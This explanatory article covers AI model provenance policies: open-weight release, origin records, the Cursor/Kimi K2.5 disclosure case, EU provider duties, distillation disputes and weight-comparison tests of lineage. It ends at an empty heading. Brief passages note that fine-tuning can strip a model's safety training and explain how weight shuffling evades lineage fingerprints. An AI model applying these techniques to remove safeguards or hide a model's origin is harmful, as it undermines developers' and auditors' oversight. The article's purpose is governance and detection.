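# AI model provenance policies and the release of open weights

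## Model weights, open release and the purpose of a provenance policy

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code that runs them, make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, change it and pass it on. A model provenance policy is a developer's written rules on where the weights it builds on came from and who may obtain the weights it makes. Developers need both kinds of rules because many start from weights that another organisation trained, and some then publish their own for anyone to download, which they cannot undo.

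### What weights are and what it takes to run them

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, divides an AI model into its architecture, its parameters (which include the weights) and the code for running it. The architecture specifies which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. To train a language model, a developer has the computer read a stretch of text, predict the next word, and adjust every weight slightly to make the correct word more likely. After repeating this on enough text, the developer saves the resulting weights as a set of files. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them, which is one reason a model's origin is hard to establish after the fact.

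The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloading the model's weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and that gap accounts for much of the appeal of open release and much of the worry about it.

Running the model falls somewhere in between. The main constraint is memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 405 gigabytes at one byte each (8-bit precision) and 810 at two bytes each (16-bit). An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that the 8-bit version needs at least eight of these chips and the 16-bit version eleven, or twelve for the longest inputs. Eight chips would cost about $200,000 and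 twelve about $300,000, before servers and electricity, though a user can also rent them by the hour. A small model with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release, meaning that a developer has made something available, from access, meaning that a given person has the money, hardware and skill to use it.

### Open weights and open source

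An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so others can use it only through an app or interface the developer controls. Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also provide what people need to modify it properly: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Where data cannot lawfully be shared, as with some medical records, a detailed description is enough. Some people objected that releasing anything less than all the data undermines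 reproducibility. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

Few well-known models meet even the softer standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had overly restrictive legal terms, or both. (The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models.) DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese company, announced its reasoning model R1 as "fully open-source", with a licence that permits commercial use. Yet according to the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, the company has documented nothing about the base model's training data except that it comprises 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of Chinese and English.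 People who download this open-weight model can run and alter it, but they cannot retrace how DeepSeek made it, so part of its origin remains unknown to them even though the weights are public.

### The range of access

There are several arrangements between keeping a model entirely in-house and letting anyone download it. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. Later levels include models that people can use only through an app (Midjourney v7) and models that customers can fine-tune, or train further, through the developer's interface (GPT-5). For a developer deciding who may have its weights, the useful comparison is how much control it keeps at each level.

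| Access | Update the model | Monitor use | Ban a user | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access: the public sends requests to the developer's servers | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Yes | Yes, by closing the service |
| Vetted access: approved users get a hosted model, often with fewer restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the developer chooses who enters | Yes |
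| Gated download: approved applicants get a copy of the weights | Only if recipients install the new version | Only what recipients report | Can refuse further copies, cannot disable an old one | Only by request or legal action |
| Unrestricted download | Only if users install the new version | No | No | No, though platforms can take copies down |

Hosted access already carries risk, since strangers can probe the model and some will get it to do things it should refuse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that customers can use a hosted fine-tuning service to override a model's safety training. But the developer can see the requests, slow them down, block the account and fix the fault for everybody. Vetted access keeps these controls and also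 lets the developer choose who uses the model. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public in this way because of its hacking abilities.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, after which a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. The table suggests that the boundary belongs one step earlier, when an approved applicant first has the files on their own machine. From then on, the developer has no technical controls and can rely only on the applicant's promise.

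Releasing the weights gives users some of the control that the developer gives up. Solaiman and colleagues note that the model behind a hosted service can change without notice, and that monitoring raises worries about surveillance, especially for people who enter sensitive material. A local copy stays the same until its owner changes it, and nobody else reads the inputs.

### Three releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company instead released a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. By May, according to MIT Technology Review (2019), OpenAI had moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release". It published a version with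 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile four research organisations studied the unreleased model, and OpenAI drew up a standard legal agreement for sharing models in this way.

OpenAI learned about GPT-2's risks during the pauses between releases. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model on their own, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that someone could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for extremist movements. Partners at Cornell found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives that small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. This was an early case of judging a release by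 its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but nine months is a short time to look, and the company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, as a gated download for researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the models leaked a week later, when a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package. Others soon hosted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Meta filed takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who conceded that "some have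 tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reports that supporters of open research thought the leak would push developers to build better safeguards, while most of the biggest companies continued to offer only chatbots and portals.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 for unrestricted download under the permissive MIT licence, together with six smaller models distilled from it, meaning they were trained on R1's outputs. It opened a website and a paid interface to R1 the same day, so open weights and a hosted business are evidently compatible. TestingCatalog's *Open-source DeepSeek R1 challenges OpenAI's o1 in advanced benchmarks* gives R1's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips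 for running DeepSeek v3, the model on which R1 is built, cost at least $256,000, so most individuals who wanted to run R1 on their own machine had to use a distilled version. R1 differed from earlier open releases in its performance, which Bengio and colleagues judge comparable on a number of benchmarks to that of OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2.

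### Why a developer cannot undo publication

Meta's takedown requests in 2023 show the limits of recalling released weights. A hosting platform can delete a model from its pages, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users with bad intentions. But copies remain on private disks, and any of them can be copied again. Flaws in released weights are also hard to repair. The owner of a hosted model can fix a flaw on its own servers, and every user gets the fix at once. A developer that has published its weights can release a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. Those who have built products on the old version may never do so, and models derived from it may still have the flaw.

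Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them. A developer unsure whether a model is dangerous can hold the weights back while it tests and still release them later. How much it gains by waiting depends on the drawbacks of delay, which are sometimes considerable. Researchers and small companies go without the model, and other groups may produce an equivalent in the meantime, as several did with GPT-2.

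The asymmetry holds only while the owner of a closed model can keep its weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Stolen weights would be as hard to recall as published ones, and they could come from a more capable model that its developer had never prepared for release.

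### What a provenance policy covers

In the broad sense, a provenance policy covers where a model's weights came from and where they may go. The term has no settled definition, and people often use it for origin alone. Researchers at the technology company Cisco, who published a "Model Provenance Constitution" in 2026, complain that laboratories, licensors and standards bodies use the term so differently that two reviewers can defensibly disagree about whether two models are related. Under the researchers' own definition, which covers only origin, two models share provenance only if a chain of derivation connects their weights. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a scheme for governing AI systems inside companies, extends the term to training data, software dependencies and modification history, all of which still concern where a model came from.

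*Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026) describes how a research project on AI for mining applies such a rule. The project's "provenance criterion" admits only pretrained weights of European or Canadian origin, and it applies to every ancestor of a model as well as to the model itself. Idefics2-8B, which the project had been using, looked acceptable and has a permissive licence, but a licence covers what users may do with weights and doesn't establish who made them. The model failed the criterion because its image-processing component came from outside Europe and Canada, and the project had to plan a move to another family of models.

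Specialists in open-weight models often consider provenance after a model's release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the task as answering "What model is this?" and finding out what people have done to it since it first appeared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats model provenance as a set of tools for identifying and tracking models, especially open-weight ones. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar model would use these tools to learn its origin, while the developer that published its ancestor would use them to learn where the weights went.

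The best reason for covering both incoming and outgoing weights in one policy is that developers build on the weights others release. They must honour the licence released with a model, and their own provenance records start from the record that accompanies it. If a company's lawyers check incoming weights while its product team decides on releases, and no rule connects the two, the company can easily publish a derivative on terms that the parent model's licence does not allow. Model provenance is also separate from the labelling of AI-generated content, which traces a text or an image to the model that produced it but does not cover where that model came from.

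### Its place among a developer's other rules

A large developer usually has several related documents already. The most prominent is the safety framework, which twelve companies published or updated in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Zhang describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has passed a given level of dangerous ability, the company must apply safeguards it has fixed in advance, which may mean admitting only verified users or not releasing the model at all. Under a provenance policy, the developer uses the test results to decide on access to the weights. The policy cannot simply reuse the framework's thresholds, because many of them assume that the developer will keep filtering requests and banning abusers. Tse and colleagues argue that a model without such protection should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability.

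The other documents depend on the policy in more practical ways. Rules on weight security apply to whatever weights the policy keeps closed. Model documentation, usually a "model card" published with the release, should record the model's origin, and California's law SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require some developers to disclose parts of their practice. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its legal "provider" once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a company that does not know what it has built on may not know which duties it has taken over. Incident response changes most, because the plan can start with switching off a hosted model but has to rely on warnings, corrected versions and requests to platforms once the weights are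 published.

Developers without a provenance policy run into trouble over the origin of their models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) documents "provenance-blind integration", in which programmers write correct, ordinary-looking code that loads a potentially vulnerable model without checking its identity or whether anyone has tampered with it. The same vulnerable models turned up in source code, software packages, derivative models and finished applications, and existing records only partly linked these places. A company in this position cannot tell its customers whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. It may also be embarrassed over a base model it never disclosed, as the coding-tool company Cursor was.

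A developer with no rule for who must approve the publication of weights, and on what evidence, risks releasing them without anyone really making the decision. The choice tends to fall to whoever keeps the launch calendar, and the announcement already has a date by the time test results arrive. By contrast, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access through an interface followed, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

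A leak is the hardest case to handle without a plan. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a U.S. Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak. They said the company "should have known" that the model would spread and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed that risk. They relied on public documents, so Meta may have done more internally. Their questions are still a fair list of what a policy has to settle. They asked how the company had estimated the chance of the weights reaching people it had not approved, how it had chosen the researchers who received access, how it had protected the files, how it was tracking copies, and whether it had guidelines for when not to release a model publicly. A developer can write down its answers before the first download.

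## Recording and disclosing where a model's weights came from

An origin record documents which weights a developer started from, the terms on which it obtained them, and what it has done to them since. The developer has to write most of this down at the time, because nobody can work it out from the finished weights. A useful record has about six items.

| Item | What to write down | What it is for |
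|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, maker and exact version | Finding every affected product when someone discovers a flaw in the parent, and answering buyers who ask |
| Licence | The full text as it stood on the day of download | Meeting duties such as credit to the maker, and knowing what terms a derivative may carry |
| Changes | Each round of further training, merging or compression, with its date | Deciding which of the parent's test results still apply, and tracing an incident to the step that caused it |
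| Training data | What the developer added, and what the parent's maker has disclosed | Answering copyright questions and looking for inherited errors or bias |
| Compute | The amount of computation spent on the base and on the changes | Working out who is legally responsible for the result |
| File hashes | One for each file of weights received or published | Checking that nobody has swapped or altered a file |

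A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one byte of the file will almost certainly produce a different hash, so a developer can compare hashes to check that its copy of the weights matches the one the maker published. Matching hashes don't show who trained the weights, though. Fine-tuning or compressing the model also changes the hash, and a developer without a written record then has to compare the weights directly.

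The entry for training data will usually have gaps. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists the finished weights but no base weights, and notes that the model's public code repository contains no training code. A company that builds on Kimi K2.5 can describe its own additions in full, but it can describe the original model's training data only as far as Moonshot has. It should state what is missing, since a customer may take a blank entry to mean there was nothing to report.

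*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report many of the same items to a national government registry before deployment, including the compute used in training and retraining and the amount, type and provenance of the data. Developers would check their entries twice a year. The proposal covers only the most capable "frontier" models, with a threshold above any model deployed by September 2024. Most derivatives of smaller models would never enter such a registry, so the developer's own record is likely to be the only one.

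### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A developer can keep a good record and still not publish it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched its programming model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor called the model "frontier-level" in its launch post. Cursor credited the gains to its first run of continued pretraining (further training on a large body of text), which gave it a stronger base for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results on tasks). The post did not mention whose model Cursor had continued to train.

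According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". The first part pointed to Kimi K2.5 and "rl" to reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and Fynn thought the failure to block it for Composer 2 was "probably an oversight". Cursor soon blocked it, but Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views.

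Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, quickly confirmed the connection. In a 20 March post reproduced by Dataconomy, he wrote that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, conceded "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have been meeting a condition of Moonshot's licence at launch. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with this one condition added, which a commenter quotes in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" on its user interface. The condition also covers products that use a derivative of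 the model, so further training would not have exempted Cursor.

At least two Moonshot employees posted that Cursor was not authorised to use the model this way, then deleted their posts. But on 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reprints the full statement.

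Moonshot's statement is good evidence that Cursor had permission, since Moonshot was the party with grounds to complain, but it does not mention the display requirement. Disclosure also mattered to Cursor's customers, because some government and corporate buyers want to know whether a product contains a Chinese model, and they could not have learned this from the launch post. VentureBeat suspects that Cursor kept quiet partly because of those buyers and partly because investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company. Sanger's apology, as reported, gives no reason.

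A company in Cursor's position also needs to know which version it has, because Moonshot's terms differ between versions. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 has the same thresholds but requires the words "Kimi K2". For Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, Willison (2026) found a stricter rule for companies that sell access to hosted models. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use once it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over twelve months. A developer that recorded only "Kimi, modified MIT" could not tell which terms applied.

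### How much the base matters after further training

Companies like Cursor have an obvious interest in arguing that the base model matters little after enough further training, and Robinson's figure supports that argument. Robinson said the extra compute was why Composer 2's evaluation results were "very different". VentureBeat made a similar point, citing Cursor's method for training a model to summarise its own work during long tasks. Cursor reported that this method halved the errors that summarising introduces, compared with a carefully prompted alternative. Cursor had already used the method in Composer 1.5, so Moonshot can take little credit for it.

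Cursor's research is a reason to doubt the argument. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5, describes how the company chose its base model. Cursor tested how well models predicted the code in its own codebase, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently they would run. The company probably wouldn't have run these tests if the choice made no difference.

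The researchers also gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then applied the same brief fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning to each version. Versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence, and the experiment varied the extra pretraining rather than the original base. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning builds on a model's existing abilities and does not erase differences in the starting point.

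Several uses of an origin record don't depend on this argument. Moonshot's licence applied to Composer 2 regardless of what share of the compute Cursor had supplied. Developers also can't tell from the compute used in each stage of training whether a particular flaw in the parent model survived. They have to test for that flaw, and they won't know to do so if they don't know which model the parent was.

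By May 2026 Cursor was naming the base model at launch. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the new model as built on the same version of Kimi K2.5, although The Decoder reports that 85% of the compute this time went into Cursor's own training. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch, which would have no outside base model to disclose.

### How licences and documentation fade along a lineage

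Composer 2 is one step away from its parent, but chains of derivatives on Hugging Face can run for many steps. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the public record survives along such chains. They collected details of 2,142,823 model repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between parents and derivatives. They then looked for licence terms that restrict harmful uses such as surveillance or malware. They found 1,916 models that had such restrictions and no parent, and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A rule-based program classified the licences and matched the checked answers for 95% of 200 test texts.

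The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved roughly every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would show one after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also estimated how often an auditor could tell from public material which terms applied. The figure was 38% for direct derivatives, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because by then an auditor could decide fewer than a fifth of cases. The first step may matter more to a developer, because more than three in five direct derivatives already lacked the evidence, even though their restricted parent was just one step away.

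The main cause is missing licence information. When someone fine-tunes a model, the new weights automatically keep much of the parent's ability, but a person has to restate the licence by hand. Merging creates a further problem because the parents may have conflicting terms. Merged models had a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when their parents' terms conflicted, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. This effect is small, and differences in the models' ages could explain part of it.

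For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute derivative software to keep it under the same terms, and scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. The researchers attribute the difference between packages and models to the explicit, machine-readable lists of dependencies that software packages include. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the two halves of the study use different measures and start from different kinds of licence. Also, a package usually refers to its dependency, whereas a derivative model contains an altered copy of its parent.

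Xu and colleagues then simulated what Hugging Face could do about missing licences. Under one rule, a derivative without stated terms would inherit its parent's. This did not move the horizon when the platform applied it to fewer than half of the affected models, largely because many chains have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every model to have declared terms had an effect at lower enforcement, and moved the horizon to an average of 19.8 steps at 75% enforcement. Part of that gain is artificial, because the simulation marks a model as restricted when nobody knows its terms. An auditor then gets an answer that may be wrong.

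The researchers prefer methods that keep licence terms attached to the weights, such as cryptographically signed chains of licences, but these are at an early stage. For now, a developer should trace a model back to the original model it derives from and read that model's licence, because a restriction can still be binding even if every later model page omits it.

### Who answers for a derivative model

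The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but does not settle who the provider is after another company modifies the model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes this gap. The European Commission (2025) filled it in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. Under section 3.2, the modifier becomes the provider only if its changes are significant. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

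Composer 2 passes this test on Robinson's figure. If the base accounts for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor's further training used three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the threshold of one third. For Composer 2.5, where the base accounts for 15%, further training used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base. In general, a company exceeds the threshold once its own training makes up more than a quarter of the total.

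The wide margin is useful because Robinson and the Commission may count compute differently. For models without systemic risk (the potential for large-scale harm), the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate the model's attempts at each task, and Robinson's figure doesn't separate this from the compute used to update the weights. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its compute counted.

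If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably the provider of the modified model. Its duties cover only its own modification. It must document the changes and the new training data, have a copyright policy for that data and publish a summary of it. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk has heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission counts the operations used to train the base model. With the base at a quarter of the total, Composer 2 would exceed this threshold if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5.

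If a company doesn't know how much compute went into its base model and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the relative test with a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. Companies that build on open weights are especially likely to need the fixed threshold, because the Act exempts the makers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from giving them technical documentation. Those makers must still publish a summary of their training data. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission excludes licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

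Compute is also an imperfect guide to how much a model has changed. A company can train away a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original compute, and under the indicative test it would not become the provider of the resulting, more dangerous model. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first and wrote that it might change its approach. Its *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

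### Distillation as a disputed kind of origin

Distillation passes abilities from a "teacher" model to a "student" model without copying the teacher's weights. To make the six smaller models distilled from R1, DeepSeek started with Qwen and Llama weights, so those models are also derived from Qwen and Llama in the ordinary sense.

People disagree about whether the teacher model in distillation counts as an ancestor of the student. Xu and colleagues include distillation among the links in their family tree, alongside fine-tuning and merging. When the European Commission adds up a student's training compute, it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, and only if those outputs are not public. A small student of a teacher trained with a great deal of compute can therefore stay well below the threshold for systemic risk,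 though the Commission can still designate it on other grounds.

Distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026, when American officials accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models without permission. The White House addressed the complaint in a memorandum of 23 April. Outsiders have difficulty checking such an accusation. The student model may share no files with the teacher, the model it was distilled from, so comparing file hashes doesn't help. The best evidence is often the teacher's request logs, which the accuser holds.

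A developer facing this charge could reply that its model picked up the teacher's habits from the public web, where AI-written text is now common. The Commission's guidelines support this reply somewhat, since they acknowledge that published synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This defense is much weaker if logs show millions of systematic requests from linked accounts. The developer could instead admit the requests and argue that customers are allowed to learn from answers they have paid for. The dispute would then depend on the terms of service, and on whether breaking them is a breach of contract or something closer to theft.

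A developer can at least list every teacher model whose outputs it deliberately trained on, with the terms that applied and the rough quantity. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2 but, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes, did not disclose which model generated them.

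## Testing whether one model descends from another

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, and its field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models documented no parent. Uploaders can also present a modified copy of someone else's model as trained from scratch, and usually no one checks the claim.

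Disputes over whether one model descends from another are hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the weights varied within each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer patterns. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

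Researchers who have both models' weights can test whether one model descends from the other by comparing the weights directly. Otherwise, they can only compare how the two models respond to the same inputs.

### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who train the same design on the same data from different random starts will end up with unrelated weights at matching positions. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. To compare two models, a researcher can therefore treat each model's weights, listed in the same order, as an arrow in many dimensions and compute the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

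Their tool, modelDNA, takes about two minutes to sample 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It combines the cosine with three other signals, including the layer-by-layer spread from the Pangu dispute, and converts them into a probability. The threshold for a match is 0.90. The researchers tried the tool on 15 models whose parentage the original developers had documented. They scored 13 of these against eight candidate parents, and the true parent ranked first every time. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for any of 107 wrong pairings was 0.66. They left the other two models out of the scoring because they expected the tool to perform poorly on them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48, and modelDNA found no match.

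modelDNA can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the merged model's sampled weights are roughly the same average of the parents' samples, and the tool can solve for the proportions. The maker of Monarch-7B published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and modelDNA recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents, and the percentages mean little if a true parent isn't on it.

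Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat the simple cosine by shuffling the hidden units inside a layer and rearranging their connections to match. The order of these units is arbitrary, so the model's outputs stay the same, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled fine-tuned versions of four well-known models this way, and the cosine lost more than 93% of its signal each time.

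Their own method, the centered residual signature, is immune to this trick. In each block of the model, one matrix of weights (W_in) feeds the hidden units and another (W_out) reads them. The method multiplies the two:

M = W_out × W_in

Shuffling the hidden units changes both matrices, but the changes cancel in the product. M on its own is still no evidence of descent, because training tends to give it a strong diagonal in unrelated models too. The method therefore subtracts the average of the diagonal:

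R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of those entries, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder is specific to one training run. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, averaged over all blocks.

Thakur and Khoury first tested the score on language models of about 30 million parameters that they had trained themselves. Descendants scored at least 0.855, even after losing 70% of their weights, and models that shared no weights scored at most 0.004. They then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Its chat version and Vicuna, a fine-tuned derivative, scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. The other seven, which were trained independently, scored below 0.001. The method works only on models with the same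 number of layers and the same width, and a determined attacker can weaken it. In small test networks, pushing the score down to the threshold reduced performance by about 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, designed a spectral fingerprint to also compare models of different sizes. It uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. For each matrix, they square the singular values, add them up and take the square root, which gives one number for the matrix's overall strength. They then track that number from the first layer to the last, resample the models' curves to the same length, and correlate them.

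Chen and colleagues tested 57 pairs of models (the paper's figure of over 110 includes a copy of each pair with random noise added). Pairs with a common base scored at least 0.997 and pairs of different sizes from one series scored at most 0.930, so the fingerprint separated these two groups perfectly. It was less good at telling models of one series from models with independent origins: a random same-series pair scored higher than a random pair with independent origins 85% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, which different companies trained, scored 0.62, higher than the 0.45 for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Chen and colleagues describe the scores as robust to noise, but the score for two sizes of Gemma fell from 0.62 to 0.03 when they added noise.

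Bin Adil and Aamir give 0.3 to 0.7 as the normal range for unrelated models under the layer-spread method, well below the 0.927 reported for Huawei's Pangu. But when Chen and colleagues ran the method on 27 pairs of models with independent origins, five pairs scored above 0.927. Pangu's score is therefore weak evidence that Huawei copied anything, though it doesn't rule out copying.

### Comparing behaviour

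An outsider testing a closed model has to work from its answers. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each statement, they recorded each model's 20 most probable next tokens. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Most of their analysis uses a late internal layer, which requires the weights, but the final output sorted models into families slightly better. The top five output tokens alone sorted them fairly well.

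Pairs consisting of a fine-tuned model and its base had an average score of 0.39, against 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship. But pairs of models from the Pythia series, which share training data but not weights, averaged 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the averages for these two kinds of related pairs were similar, at 0.33 and 0.35. There were only three pairs of each kind, but further comparisons with models that other organisations had trained on the same data gave similar results. A high score may therefore mean only that two developers used similar data.

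The test was better at narrowing a search than at identifying the exact base model. Wu and colleagues took five of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and ranked 33 candidate base models for each. The true base was always in the top two but ranked first only once. In most of the other cases, a close relative ranked first, such as the chat version of the same base.

The two kinds of test differ most clearly on distillation, which passes on a teacher's behaviour without its weights. After distillation, Thakur and Khoury's students, which started from fresh weights, agreed with their teachers somewhat more often, but their average lineage score was 0.002, no higher than that of unrelated models. That result is correct for a test of inherited weights, but it means such a test cannot help assess the accusations of unauthorised distillation that American officials made in 2026. A behavioural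 test might detect the teacher's influence, but it could not distinguish it from the effects of shared data or a shared base.

### Finding out which model came first

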